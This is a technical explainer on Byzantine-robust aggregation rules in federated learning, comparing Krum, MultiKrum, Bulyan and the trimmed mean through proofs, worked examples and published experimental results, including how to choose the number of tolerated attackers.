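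The bound permits this because an error of $\sigma/\sqrt d$ in each of $d$ coordinates gives a total distance of $\sqrt d\times\sigma/\sqrt d=\sigma$, the same order as Krum's. Guerraoui and colleagues therefore use the same constant for Bulyan as for Krum in their condition on how much noise in the honest updates a rule can withstand.

*AGGREGATHOR*, a 2019 paper on the training framework of that name, calls resilience weak if training converges but attackers may heavily influence where it ends up, and strong if training reaches a state it could also have reached without attackers. The paper names Bulyan and another scheme, Draco, as the only proposals that guarantee strong resilience. The second row of the table is a reason to read that claim as applying only to single coordinates.

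### What the experiments found

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested their attack and Bulyan on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They used 30 honest workers and nine Byzantine ones, and this total of 39 is the smallest that allows $f=9$. With its original sizes, Bulyan then selects 21 updates and averages only three values per coordinate. The attack, a large error in one coordinate, made the earlier rules produce ineffective models. With Bulyan, training went about as well as if the server had averaged only honest gradients.

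Without an attacker, Bulyan learned more slowly than plain averaging and needed larger batches to make up for this. It averages only three values out of 39, but these lie in the middle of 21, which makes their average more precise than that of three arbitrary values. For normally distributed noise, the median of 21 values is about as precise as the average of 14, so Bulyan's variance is nearly three times that of the plain average over 39 workers, compared with 1.3 times for MultiKrum with $m=30$.

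These experiments confirm that Bulyan fixes the weakness it was designed to fix. But the attack exploited rules that use distance alone, so its failure is little evidence of how well Bulyan resists attackers who know it is in use.

Guerraoui and colleagues compared Bulyan with Krum, the coordinate-wise median and an average over the group of $n-f$ updates with the smallest diameter, but not with MultiKrum. They trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with 15 workers who added random noise to their gradients for privacy. Bulyan did best in one of the four settings they describe in detail, with three Byzantine workers and a moderate amount of privacy noise. The attack in that setting, *little*, shifts every coordinate by a small multiple of the standard deviation of the honest updates, as the spread-out attack in the table does.

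The runs with six Byzantine workers omitted Bulyan because of the computation it requires. They also had too few workers for Bulyan, which needs at least 27 when $f=6$.

Wu and colleagues included MultiKrum in their tests of their own defence, FedGraM. They simulated 500 clients, 10% of them hostile, and drew 50 at random in each round. The table shows the highest test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, in the setting where the clients' data were most similar.

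| Attack | Plain average | Trimmed mean | MultiKrum | Bulyan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIE (the *little* attack) | 67.6 | 57.6 | 63.8 | 42.0 |
| Fang (values at or beyond the honest extremes) | 39.0 | 68.3 | 72.5 | 68.5 |
| Label flip (training on wrong labels) | 73.1 | 72.7 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| Dynamic label flip (the least likely label) | 74.0 | 73.1 | 72.7 | 67.2 |
| MinMax (limit on the largest distance to an honest update) | 49.8 | 65.3 | 73.4 | 69.3 |
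| MinSum (limit on the sum of distances to honest updates) | 23.6 | 67.3 | 17.0 | 43.5 |
| MPAF (fake clients that all push towards one poor model) | 30.0 | 61.7 | 73.0 | 68.4 |

MultiKrum beats Bulyan under six of the seven attacks. The two label-flipping attacks hardly hurt the plain average, so Bulyan's deficit of about six points under them comes mostly from discarding honest values. Under LIE, Bulyan ends up 25 points below an undefended server. The calculation with 39 clients suggests that this happens because small shifts in every coordinate pass both of Bulyan's stages, and Bulyan then dilutes them less than MultiKrum does.

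The exception is MinSum, in which the attackers send the honest average minus the largest multiple of its direction that the limit on distances allows. MultiKrum's accuracy falls to 17%, when guessing would give 10%. Bulyan does much better, but the trimmed mean, which uses no distances, beats it by 24 points. That weakens the case for Bulyan even where it outperforms MultiKrum. To protect each coordinate, a server can take a trimmed mean over all the updates, which requires only $n>2f$.

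These numbers are the best accuracies reached during training, so they overstate the performance of a rule whose model later deteriorates. When the clients' data differ more, the order of MultiKrum and Bulyan is the same under all seven attacks, but Bulyan's accuracy drops sharply. Other rules that discard unusual honest values have the same problem.

### What Bulyan costs

Bulyan's largest drawback is that it tolerates fewer attackers than Krum or MultiKrum. With 100 clients, Bulyan allows $f=24$, while Krum's original condition allows 48 and the version that Bareilles and colleagues analyse allows 49. A federation of ten hospitals can protect itself against one Byzantine member with Bulyan, and against three or four with MultiKrum.

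In the *DETOX* framework (2019), several machines repeat each computation and a majority vote removes most of the bad gradients. In one configuration, 15 gradients remained after the vote, and the rule applied next had to tolerate two Byzantine ones. MultiKrum needs at least seven gradients for that, so the server could split the 15 into two groups and run it on each. Bulyan needs at least 11, so all 15 had to stay in one group.

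Computation is a smaller problem if the server computes the distances between updates once and stores them. El Mhamdi and colleagues give a running time of order $n^2d$ for this case, the same as Krum's for large models. Recomputing the distances for each of the $n-2f$ runs would take order $n^3d$. Step 2 adds one median per parameter, and *DETOX* lists these medians among the computationally heavy parts of the rules it compares.

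Some of the techniques that make MultiKrum fast or private do not work in step 2. Random projections can still speed up the distance calculations, but the medians need the full updates. Secure protocols that reveal only the distances and the sum of the selected updates, such as ByzSecAgg, cannot run Bulyan, because the medians require the individual values. For LoRA updates, the entry-by-entry median also depends on which matrices the server applies it to.

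### When to prefer MultiKrum

Only MultiKrum can be used when $n<4f+3$, and it is usually the better choice when $n$ is only slightly above that bound. With 100 clients and $f=24$, Bulyan selects 52 updates and averages four values per coordinate, so a cluster of malicious values near the median can dominate the average. With $f=5$, it selects 90 updates and averages 80 values per coordinate, so such a cluster has much less influence and Bulyan discards fewer honest values.

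Bulyan is therefore worth considering when there are many clients, few of them are likely to be Byzantine, their data are similar, and the main worry is a large error in a few parameters. Even then, a server operator should test it against a plain trimmed mean before adopting the selection stage. If attackers are more likely to make small changes to all parameters at once, MultiKrum with $m=n-f$ is safer than Bulyan, although the MinSum result shows that MultiKrum can also fail badly.

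## What the guarantees say, and how to set the number of tolerated clients

A guarantee covers every attack under its stated assumptions, whereas an experiment tests a rule only against the attacks its designers chose. But the error a guarantee permits may be too large for it to be useful. The 2017 guarantee for Krum bounds the angle between Krum's expected output and the true gradient. Newer results for Krum and MultiKrum bound the distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest updates.

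### The angle guarantee

Blanchard and colleagues assume that every honest client sends an independent, unbiased estimate of the same gradient $g$, with expected squared error $d\sigma^2$. Here $\sigma$ is the noise in one coordinate, so the noise of the whole vector is $\sqrt d\,\sigma$. They prove that Krum's expected output lies within a distance $\eta(n,f)\sqrt d\,\sigma$ of $g$, where

$$\eta(n,f)^2=2(n-f)+\frac{2f\,\bigl[(f+1)(n-f-1)-1\bigr]}{n-2f-2} .$$

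If the gradient is longer than this distance, the expected output must point roughly the same way as $g$. The angle between them is at most $\alpha$, where

$$\sin\alpha=\frac{\eta(n,f)\sqrt d\,\sigma}{\|g\|} .$$

If the gradient is twice as long as the threshold, $\alpha=30°$. The theorem also limits the second, third and fourth moments of the output's length, so rare but very large outputs cannot undo the progress made on average.

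For 20 clients and $f=4$,

$$\eta^2=2\cdot16+\frac{8\,(5\cdot15-1)}{10}=91.2,\qquad \eta\approx9.55 .$$

With 10,000 coordinates, $\sqrt d=100$, so the gradient norm must exceed about $955\,\sigma$. This number is large mostly because $\sigma$ measures the noise in only one coordinate. The typical error of one honest update, taken over the whole vector, is $100\,\sigma$, and the gradient must be more than about 9.55 times as long as that. At $f=8$, the most that Krum's original condition allows with 20 clients, the factor is 28.4.

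Clients can meet the condition by using larger batches, because averaging over $k$ examples divides the noise by $\sqrt k$. If the noise in a single example is the same length as the gradient, each client needs at least 92 examples per update. Once the gradient has shrunk to a tenth of that length, with the noise unchanged, each client needs more than 9,000.

The seven-client example with $f=2$, where $\eta\approx7.35$, shows how little the theorem can guarantee. If we take the honest average as the true gradient and estimate the noise from the five honest updates, the threshold is 1.039 and the gradient norm is 1.040. The condition barely holds, and the permitted angle is more than 87 degrees. Krum's output in that round, however, was only 0.045 away from the honest average.

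Part of this gap comes from a loose bound in the proof, which adds up a possible error for every honest client although Krum selects only one. Even with $f=0$, the formula gives $\sqrt{2n}$, or 6.3 for 20 clients. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Krum may work well even where the theorem gives no guarantee. For the version of MultiKrum that repeats Krum $m$ times, Blanchard and colleagues sketch a proof that the same angle holds when $n$ is large enough, so averaging does not improve the guarantee.

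### Near convergence

As training approaches a minimum, the gradient shrinks towards zero but the sampling noise usually does not, so the condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the gradient converges to zero, but they assume that the condition holds at every point, which requires the noise to vanish along with the gradient.

They interpret the result more modestly, as showing that the model reaches a region where the gradient norm is at most $\eta\sqrt d\,\sigma$ and the loss is "almost flat". Inside this region, attackers can use the noise to bias the server's choice. With 20 clients and $f=4$, the region begins when the gradient is 9.55 times as long as the noise in one update. Ordinary training could still make a lot of progress there, because the average of 16 honest updates has only a quarter of the noise of one.

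Guerraoui and colleagues show that no aggregation rule can satisfy this kind of condition everywhere when clients add random noise of fixed size to every gradient for privacy. They therefore require the condition only where the gradient norm exceeds some threshold, and prove that training reaches a point with a gradient of about that size. The smallest threshold they can allow grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with larger batches and datasets. In a later note on their paper, they call the 2017 notion of resilience restrictive.

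The theorem also does not cover heterogeneous data or several local steps, because honest clients then no longer send unbiased estimates of the same gradient.

### The robustness coefficient

In 2023, Allouah and colleagues proposed a criterion that makes no assumption about where the updates come from. Take any $n$ vectors and any group $S$ of $n-f$ clients, with average $\bar u_S$. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if it always satisfies

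$$\|F(u_1,\dots,u_n)-\bar u_S\|^2\le\kappa\,V_S,\qquad V_S=\frac1{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|u_i-\bar u_S\|^2 .$$

When $S$ is the honest group, $V_S$ is the honest spread. The inequality must hold for every group because the server does not know which one is honest. The inequality does not contain the number of parameters or the length of the gradient.

A rule that meets the definition with $\kappa=8$ also meets it with $\kappa=9$, so the definition does not give each rule a single value of $\kappa$. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define a rule's robustness coefficient $\kappa^*$ as the largest possible ratio of squared error to spread, over all vectors and all groups, which is the smallest $\kappa$ for which the rule meets the definition.

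Any single example gives a lower bound on $\kappa^*$. In the first seven-client example, Krum's ratio was 1/8. In the later one, with honest values of −1 and 0 and attackers at 0.99, the honest spread is 0.24 and MultiKrum's squared error is about 0.63. The ratio is 2.64, so $\kappa^*$ is at least that large for MultiKrum with $n=7$, $f=2$ and $m=5$.

### A limit for every rule

No aggregation rule can have $\kappa^*$ below $f/(n-2f)$. The proof uses only zeros and ones as inputs, in an arrangement that Farhadkhani and colleagues used in 2022 for an older measure of robustness.

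If 16 of 20 clients send 0 and four send 1, with $f=4$, the 16 zeros may be the honest group. Their spread is zero, so a rule with a finite coefficient has to return exactly 0. But the honest group may also consist of the four ones and 12 of the zeros, with an average of 0.25 and a spread of $0.25\times0.75=0.1875$. The rule still returns 0 because it receives the same 20 numbers, so its squared error is 0.0625, one third of the spread.

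In general, the second group has average $f/(n-f)$ and spread $f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$, which gives

$$\kappa^*\ \ge\ \frac{f^2/(n-f)^2}{f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2}=\frac{f}{n-2f} .$$

With 20 clients this limit is 0.06 for $f=1$ and 0.33 for $f=4$, but 4.5 for $f=9$. Tolerating almost half the clients is possible, but the guarantee becomes very weak.

### Krum's bounds

Bareilles and colleagues prove Krum's upper bound for their own version of the score, the mean squared distance over a list of $n-f$ updates. The proof goes as follows:

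1. The mean squared distance between two members of $S$, counting each member's zero distance to itself, is $2V_S$. Each member's nearest $n-f$ updates are at least as close to it, on average, as the members of $S$. At least one member of $S$ therefore scores $2V_S$ or less, and so does Krum's choice $u_*$, which has the lowest score of all.
2. The neighbour list of $u_*$ and the group $S$ each contain $n-f$ of the $n$ clients, so they have at least $n-2f$ clients in common.
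3. For each shared client $j$ and any positive number $t$,

$$\|u_*-\bar u_S\|^2\le(1+t)\|u_*-u_j\|^2+\Bigl(1+\frac1t\Bigr)\|u_j-\bar u_S\|^2 .$$

4. Average this over the shared clients. The first distances add up to at most $(n-f)\,2V_S$ and the second to at most $(n-f)V_S$. Dividing by at least $n-2f$ gives

$$\|u_*-\bar u_S\|^2\le\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\Bigl[2(1+t)+1+\frac1t\Bigr]V_S .$$

The bracket is smallest at $t=1/\sqrt2$, where it equals $(1+\sqrt2)^2\approx5.83$. At $t=1$ it equals 6, the constant in the earlier bound by Allouah and colleagues. For $n=20$ and $f=4$, the bound improves from 8 to 7.77.

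The lower bound comes from an example in which the honest clients disagree. Nine honest clients send 1, seven honest clients send 0, and the four Byzantine clients also send 0. Each of the 11 clients at 0 needs five distant clients to fill its list of 16, while each client at 1 needs seven, so Krum returns 0. The honest average is 0.5625 and the honest spread is 0.246, so the ratio of squared error to spread is $9/7\approx1.29$. For any even $n$, the same construction gives $(n-2)/(n-2f+2)$.

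### MultiKrum's bounds

The upper bound for Krum applies to MultiKrum with any $m\le n-f$, because the proof limits the average squared error of the selected updates. A second argument shows the benefit of averaging. At most $f$ of the $m$ selected updates lie outside the honest group, so their share of the average falls as $m$ grows. For $m=n-f$, this gives

$$\kappa^*\le\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{2f}{n-f}}+\frac f{n-f}\right)^2 .$$

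The inequality sign in the paper's theorem for general $m$ is reversed, but the proof establishes an upper bound. With 20 clients and $f=4$, the bound is 7.77 for every $m$ up to 9, then falls to 4.43 at $m=16$.

*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) also lists upper bounds for the simpler rules. The table gives the values for 20 clients and $f=4$.

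| Rule | $\kappa^*$ is at least | $\kappa^*$ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.33 | no general limit |
| Krum | 1.29 | 7.77 |
| MultiKrum, $m=16$ | 1.33 | 4.43 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.33 | 7.11 |
| Geometric median | 0.33 | 7.11 |

The intervals for Krum and MultiKrum overlap, so these numbers do not prove that MultiKrum is more robust. Krum's true coefficient could be 1.3 and MultiKrum's 4.4, or MultiKrum's could be lower. Bareilles and colleagues' statement that MultiKrum's bounds are never worse than Krum's is correct for the upper bounds, but here MultiKrum's lower bound is slightly higher.

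The trimmed mean has the lowest upper bound in the table, which agrees with its good results compared with Bulyan and MultiKrum under the MinSum attack. Its advantage disappears when $f$ is close to half of $n$. For $f=9$, its upper bound is about 149, compared with 32 for Krum. These bounds limit what the attackers can do, but the actual worst cases may be much milder.

The examples behind the two lower bounds also show why $m$ is hard to choose on theoretical grounds. In the first, seven honest clients send 0, nine send 1, and the four attackers send 0. In the second, four honest clients send −1, twelve send 0, and the four attackers send a value just below 1. The middle columns of the table below give the ratio of squared error to honest spread.

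| $m$ | Attackers join the zeros | Attackers just below 1 | Upper bound over all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Krum) | 1.29 | 0.33 | 7.77 |
| 12 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 6.16 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 4.43 |

Setting $m=12$ gives the best worst case against these two attacks. The upper bounds are better for $m=16$, but a third attack could change the order. The default of $m=n-f$ therefore still rests more on experiments than on theory.

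### Was the 2026 proof the first?

Farhadkhani and colleagues bounded the error of the same rule in 2022, calling it Multi-Krum\*, before Bareilles and colleagues claimed the first proof in February 2026. The 2022 result also covers every $m\le n-f$.

Farhadkhani and colleagues measure the error against the diameter $D$ of the honest group, the largest distance between two honest updates, instead of the spread. For $m=n-f$, they prove that the error is at most $\lambda D$, where

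$$\lambda=\frac f{n-f}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{n-f}{n-2f}}\right).$$

This implies a bound on $\kappa^*$. The two honest updates that are farthest apart contribute at least $D^2/2$ to the sum of squared distances from the honest average, so $D^2\le2(n-f)V_S$ and therefore $\kappa^*\le2(n-f)\lambda^2$.

For $n=20$ and $f=4$, this gives 9.29, so the 2022 result already implied that MultiKrum is robust in the newer sense. Bareilles and colleagues were the first to bound $\kappa^*$ directly, and their bound for this $f$, 4.43, is less than half as large. They also add the lower bounds.

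With a single Byzantine client, the older result is stronger. For $n=20$ and $f=1$, it gives an upper bound of $\kappa^*\le0.43$ for MultiKrum, while the 2026 formula gives 1.92. Krum's lower bound here is 0.90. Together, the two papers prove that MultiKrum with $m=19$ has a better worst case than Krum when one client in 20 is Byzantine. For $f\ge2$, the intervals for 20 clients overlap again.

### From one round to a trained model

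A bound on $\kappa$ concerns a single round. Allouah and colleagues show what it implies for training by gradient descent in which each honest client sends the exact gradient of its own loss. Let $\mathcal L$ be the average loss of the honest clients, $\mathcal L_0$ its starting value and $\mathcal L^*$ its lowest possible value. Assume that the spread of the honest gradients never exceeds $G^2$, so that $G$ measures heterogeneity, and that the gradient of $\mathcal L$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. After $T$ rounds with step size $1/L$, the server returns a model $\hat x$ with

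$$\|\nabla\mathcal L(\hat x)\|^2\le4\kappa G^2+\frac{4L(\mathcal L_0-\mathcal L^*)}{T} .$$

With more training, the second term disappears but the first remains. If the clients' data are so similar that $G=0$, the gradient goes to zero despite the attackers.

A calculation for one round explains the form of the result. Let $R$ be the server's aggregate. For a step of $R/L$,

$$\text{new loss}\ \le\ \text{old loss}-\frac1{2L}\Bigl(\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2-\|R-\nabla\mathcal L\|^2\Bigr).$$

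The last squared distance is the rule's squared error, which is at most $\kappa G^2$. The loss must therefore fall while the squared gradient norm exceeds $\kappa G^2$. Below that level, attackers may be able to stop progress. The theorem's constants are larger because the server cannot see the true gradient and must use the length of the aggregate to choose which model to return.

With 20 clients, $f=4$ and MultiKrum's upper bound of 4.43, the theorem limits the final gradient norm to $4.2\,G$. The limit is $5.6\,G$ for Krum and $3.3\,G$ for the trimmed mean.

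A model with one parameter $x$ shows how weak such a limit can be. Suppose client $i$ has the loss $(x-c_i)^2/2$, which is smallest at $x=c_i$. The best shared model is the average of the honest $c_i$, and $G$ is their standard deviation. The theorem guarantees that MultiKrum ends within 4.2 standard deviations of the average. But none of the 16 honest $c_i$ can be more than $\sqrt{15}\approx3.9$ standard deviations from their average, so the theorem allows a result farther from the average than any honest client's $c_i$. The one-round calculation is more favourable, since it guarantees progress until the distance is 2.1 standard deviations.

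Allouah and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient norm below order $(f/n)\,G^2$, so some error is unavoidable. A rule reaches this order if its $\kappa$ shrinks in proportion to $f/n$, but Krum's does not. With 100 clients and $f=3$, Krum's $\kappa$ is at least 1.02, while the lower bound for any rule is 0.03. Averaging each update with its nearest neighbours before applying Krum reduces $\kappa$ to the optimal order, $f/n$.

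The theorem also assumes exact gradients. With small random batches, sampling noise adds to the spread, so the remaining error can be larger.

### Setting $f$ too high

All these bounds take $f$ to be both the number of Byzantine clients and the number the server has set. In practice the server has to guess. Chen and colleagues examine what happens when the guess is wrong. Write $b$ for the true number of Byzantine clients and keep $f$ for the setting. They prove that when $b\le f$, every rule that is robust at setting $f$ has a coefficient of at least

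$$\frac f{n-b-f}$$

against $b$ attackers.

An example with zeros and ones again shows the reason. Let 11 of 20 clients send 0 and nine send 1. A rule set to $f=9$ has to return 0, because the nine clients that sent 1 might all be Byzantine. If only four clients are actually Byzantine and all four sent 0, the honest clients favour 1 by nine to seven, but the rule still returns 0. Even with no attacker, it ignores nine honest clients, and its ratio is $9/11\approx0.82$.

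With four Byzantine clients, raising $f$ from the correct value of 4 to 9 increases the universal limit from 0.33 to 1.29. The upper bound that Chen and colleagues give for Krum, $6(n-b)/(n-b-f)$, rises from 8 to 13.7. If the server uses MultiKrum with $m=n-f$, raising $f$ also lowers $m$. At $f=9$, MultiKrum averages 11 updates and leaves out at least five of the 16 honest ones.

A correct guess hardly helps Krum in this example. Krum already returns 0 with $f=4$, which gives it a ratio of 1.29. With other rules, lowering $f$ can avoid this ratio.

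For training with several local steps, Chen and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match only up to a constant factor. Their best upper bound is 84 times the lower bound, while raising $f$ from 4 to 9 multiplies the lower bound by less than four. The theory therefore shows that the best achievable guarantee gets worse as $f$ grows, but not how much accuracy a particular system would lose.

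Rules with no $f$ to choose also have this drawback. With 20 clients and no attackers, for example, the coefficient of the coordinate-wise median is also $9/11$. In effect, the median is always set to tolerate nearly half the clients being Byzantine.

### Setting $f$ too low

If $b>f$, the error can be unlimited. Chen and colleagues prove this for some robust rules but not all, using the trimmed mean as their example. Suppose 15 honest clients send 0, five Byzantine clients send 1,000, and the server has set $f=4$. The trimmed mean removes the four largest and four smallest values, so one value of 1,000 remains among the 12 it averages, and the result is about 83. MultiKrum with $m=16$ selects 16 updates, but only 15 are honest, so it includes one from an attacker and returns 62.5. Larger attack values increase both errors without limit.

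Krum withstands this attack and still returns 0, because an honest client needs only one distant attacker to fill its list of 16, while an attacker needs 11 distant honest clients.

A sixth attacker is enough to defeat Krum. If 14 honest clients send 0, five attackers send 1,500 and the sixth sends 100, every honest client has the sixth attacker and one remote attacker on its list, with a total squared distance of $100^2+1500^2=2{,}260{,}000$. The sixth attacker has all 14 honest clients and one remote attacker on its list, for a total of $14\times100^2+1400^2=2{,}100{,}000$. The sixth attacker's total is smaller, so Krum returns 100. If the attackers multiply all their values by a thousand, it returns 100,000. The old attack on the sum of all distances works again once the attackers outnumber the places that Krum leaves off its lists.

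Setting $f$ too low is therefore the more serious mistake, because it can remove the guarantee, while setting it too high keeps the guarantee and makes the model somewhat worse. Chen and colleagues recommend exceeding the true number of Byzantine clients by as little as possible. An operator who does not know that number is safer starting from the largest plausible one.

### Allowing for random selection

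In a federation where the same ten hospitals take part in every round, $f$ can be the number of members that could plausibly fail or turn hostile at once. When the server draws clients at random from a large population, the number of Byzantine clients varies from round to round, and $f$ has to be large enough for rounds that draw more of them than usual.

Suppose 10% of the population is Byzantine and each round has 50 clients, so that five of them are Byzantine on average. If the server sets $f=5$, the true number exceeds $f$ in 38% of rounds. This falls to 0.9% of rounds with $f=10$, and to about one round in 57,000 with $f=15$.

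A larger $f$ adds safety but makes the universal limit, $f/(n-b-f)$, worse. In a typical round of 50 clients, five of them Byzantine, the limit is 0.13 for $f=5$, 0.29 for $f=10$ and 0.50 for $f=15$. Larger rounds need a proportionally smaller margin because the number of Byzantine clients varies less relative to its expected value. With 1,000 clients per round, $f=140$ gives about the same protection as $f=15$ does with 50, although it is only 1.4 times the expected number of Byzantine clients instead of three times.

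This calculation depends on the assumed 10%. An attacker who can easily register new devices can raise that share, so the server would have to limit registrations as well as adjust $f$.

### Rules that estimate $f$

*Secure and Private Federated Learning* (Yang and Imam, 2025) describes two rules that infer the number of Byzantine clients from the distances between clients. The earlier rule, rKrum, sorts the squared distances from each client to the others and looks for where the small distances end and the large ones begin. It chooses the split that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the distances on each side and their average, then uses that split to estimate how many clients are Byzantine.

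Yang and Imam report that rKrum tends to set $f$ too low, especially when some updates are extreme. A few very large distances shift the split upward, so that it groups more moderate attackers with the honest clients. Their newer rule, ArKrum, first removes any distance that is farther above the median than the smallest distance is below it. It then estimates $f$ separately for each client, picks the client with the lowest Krum score, and averages the updates nearest to that client.

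They tested ArKrum with 100 clients, 48 of them Byzantine, on MNIST and on 1.6 million tweets labelled by sentiment. Its accuracy was comparable to that of Krum and MultiKrum in most cases, which is encouraging because those two rules need $f$ in advance. But the attacks were large random noise, smaller random noise and flipped labels, and the attackers never coordinated their updates to mislead the estimate.

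Estimating $f$ separately for each client makes such an attack possible. Suppose four of 20 clients send the same vector, far from those of the 16 honest clients. For each of the four, three distances are zero and the other 16 are large, so the split makes the honest clients look Byzantine. With an estimate of 16, the score covers only $20-16-2=2$ neighbours, both of them copies, so it is zero. To prevent this, the server has to cap each estimate below $n/2$.

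Yang and Imam justify their filter by arguing that the median update must come from an honest client, because fewer than half the clients are Byzantine. An honest majority keeps the median within the range of the honest values, but the median itself can still come from an attacker. Estimating the number of attackers from distances also misses those who stay within the spread of the honest updates. A server can use such an estimate to raise $f$ when the distances look suspicious, but it should not lower $f$ below the largest number of attackers it considers plausible just because the distances look normal.

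## When honest clients differ: failures of distance rules and their remedies

The guarantees for Krum and MultiKrum weaken as honest updates move apart. The 2017 angle guarantee holds only when the gradient is several times longer than the noise in one update. The robustness coefficient is multiplied by the honest spread to bound the error, so a large spread permits a large error. Part of the spread is sampling noise, which averages out over time, but the rest comes from heterogeneity among clients and persists.

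### How much harm fits inside the honest spread

Suppose each client sends one number, and the honest values follow a normal distribution. A Byzantine value one standard deviation below the honest average is closer to that average than about a third of the honest values are, so the server cannot reject it by distance without rejecting those honest values too.

Four such clients lower the plain average by 0.2. If the honest average is only 0.1, as it may be late in training, the result has the wrong sign. Honest noise can also flip the sign in a single round, but unlike the attackers' bias, it mostly cancels over time.

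Two attacks published in 2019 exploited the variation among honest updates. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) recounts how small coordinated biases can defeat Krum when honest updates vary enough to hide them. Such biases can also make the coordinate-wise median point against the true gradient. According to Farhadkhani and colleagues, Bulyan also fails under these attacks, because its proof assumes that the noise vanishes near a minimum, which is often false in practice.

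### Two groups of honest hospitals

Differences between clients' data can harm training even when every client is honest. Suppose ten hospitals train a model with one parameter $x$. The best value is $x=1$ for the six that treat adults and $x=0$ for the four that treat children. A hospital whose best value is $c$ has the loss $(x-c)^2/2$ and sends the update $c-x$. The server sets $f=3$.

Each Krum score has $10-3-2=5$ terms. An adult hospital's update is identical to five others, so it scores 0. A children's hospital's update is identical to only three others, so its score also includes terms for two adult updates and equals 2. Krum therefore returns the adult update. Because $x$ cancels in the difference between two updates, Krum makes the same choice in every round, and the model ends at $x=1$.

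| | Plain average ($x=0.6$) | Krum ($x=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at adult hospitals | 0.08 | 0 |
| Loss at children's hospitals | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Average loss over all ten | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Krum nearly triples the children's loss, while the overall loss rises much less. An operator who tracks only overall accuracy could miss how poorly the model performs for children.

MultiKrum with $m=7$ averages the updates from the six adult hospitals and one children's hospital, which gives 0.86. The trimmed mean drops the three largest and three smallest values and averages the rest, which gives 0.75, closer to the honest average of 0.6.

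If only three of the ten hospitals treated children, any robust rule with $f=3$ would have to ignore them, because all three might be Byzantine. Four hospitals cannot all be Byzantine when $f=3$, so in the original example Krum ignores more honest data than robustness requires.

### Accuracy lost with no attacker present

Li and colleagues measured this loss with 20 clients. They split each class of images among the clients at random and very unevenly, so some clients had no images of some classes. The table shows test accuracy in percent without any attacker, when each client sends one gradient per round.

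| Rule | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, different data | MNIST, different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.4 | 81.2 | 96.7 |
| Krum | 67.5 | 10.0 | 78.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 78.8 | 10.0 | 80.1 |
| Geometric median | 63.3 | 17.1 | 57.6 |

On CIFAR-10, when clients held different data, Krum did no better than guessing among the ten classes, which gives 10% accuracy. With 50 local steps per round it reached 27.1%, compared with 63.4% for the plain average. Krum returns a single client's update, which reflects only the classes that client holds.

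In the same tests, the trimmed mean lost almost nothing, but this does not show that trimming is harmless when clients' data differ. On MNIST, the trimmed mean matched the plain average to two decimal places in all four settings without attackers, which suggests that it had been set to trim nothing.

These figures are overall accuracies, so they do not show which clients lost most. An operator can find out by training without attackers, once with the plain average and once with the robust rule, and comparing accuracy for each class or group of clients. In the hospital example, this comparison would reveal the drop in accuracy for children.

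### Client momentum

Momentum reduces the part of the spread that comes from sampling noise. Each client keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that instead of the latest gradient:

1. Client $i$ starts with the zero vector, $m_{i,0}=0$.
2. In round $t$ it computes a gradient $g_{i,t}$ and sets

$$m_{i,t}=\beta\,m_{i,t-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_{i,t},$$

where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that all clients share.

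3. It sends $m_{i,t}$, and the server applies its aggregation rule to these vectors.

If the noise in a client's updates is independent from round to round, momentum eventually reduces its variance to $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$ of the original, or one nineteenth when $\beta=0.9$. Honest clients' momentums are therefore closer together, which leaves attackers less room to deviate without being rejected. The clients must do the averaging, because if the server smooths its own output instead, the updates that enter the aggregation rule are as noisy as before.

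For clients with similar data, combining momentum with a suitable aggregation rule fixes the weakness in the 2017 guarantee near convergence. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that training with this combination can make the gradient as small as desired, even though the noise in each gradient never shrinks. In their tests on three image datasets, momentum and a robust rule worked best together, and either one alone did poorly against some attacks.

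Momentum averages past gradients, so it lags behind the gradient at the current model. The averaged gradients have a mean age of nine rounds with $\beta=0.9$ and 99 rounds with $\beta=0.99$. Clients also have to take part regularly, because a phone that joins for a single round has no history to average, and its first message is only $1-\beta$ times as long as its gradient.

Momentum averages out each client's own noise but does not reduce heterogeneity, so the adult and children's hospitals would still differ by 1. Allouah and colleagues prove a bound for training with momentum in which the noise terms shrink as the number of rounds grows, but a term of $36\kappa G^2$ remains, where $G^2$ is an upper bound on the spread of the honest clients' exact gradients.

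### Bucketing

Bucketing averages small random groups of updates before the robust rule compares them:

1. The server shuffles the $n$ updates.
2. It divides them into buckets of $s$ updates and averages each bucket.
3. It applies the rule to the roughly $n/s$ averages.

Averaging honest updates in random buckets of $s$ reduces their spread to about $1/s$ of its original value and often combines unusual clients with typical ones. If the server pairs the ten hospitals at random, then in 95% of rounds at least two of the five pairs contain one hospital of each kind, so Krum can often choose an update that represents both groups.

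However, one Byzantine client corrupts its whole bucket. If three of ten hospitals are Byzantine, they can corrupt three of the five pairs, which leaves the rule without an honest majority. With buckets of two, the federation can tolerate at most two Byzantine hospitals, compared with four for a rule that needs only $n>2f$ and is applied without bucketing.

The benefit also depends on how the hospitals are randomly paired. In about one round in 21, no pair contains both kinds of hospital, and bucketed Krum returns the adult update as before. Allouah and colleagues criticise the method because random grouping reduces the spread on average but offers much less protection in the worst case.

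### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues proposed a replacement that uses no randomness. It also needs $f$, and it works in front of any robust rule:

1. For each client $i$, the server finds the $n-f$ updates nearest to $u_i$, counting $u_i$ itself. Call this list $M_i$.
2. It replaces $u_i$ by the average of that list,

$$y_i=\frac1{n-f}\sum_{j\in M_i}u_j .$$

3. It applies the rule to $y_1,\dots,y_n$.

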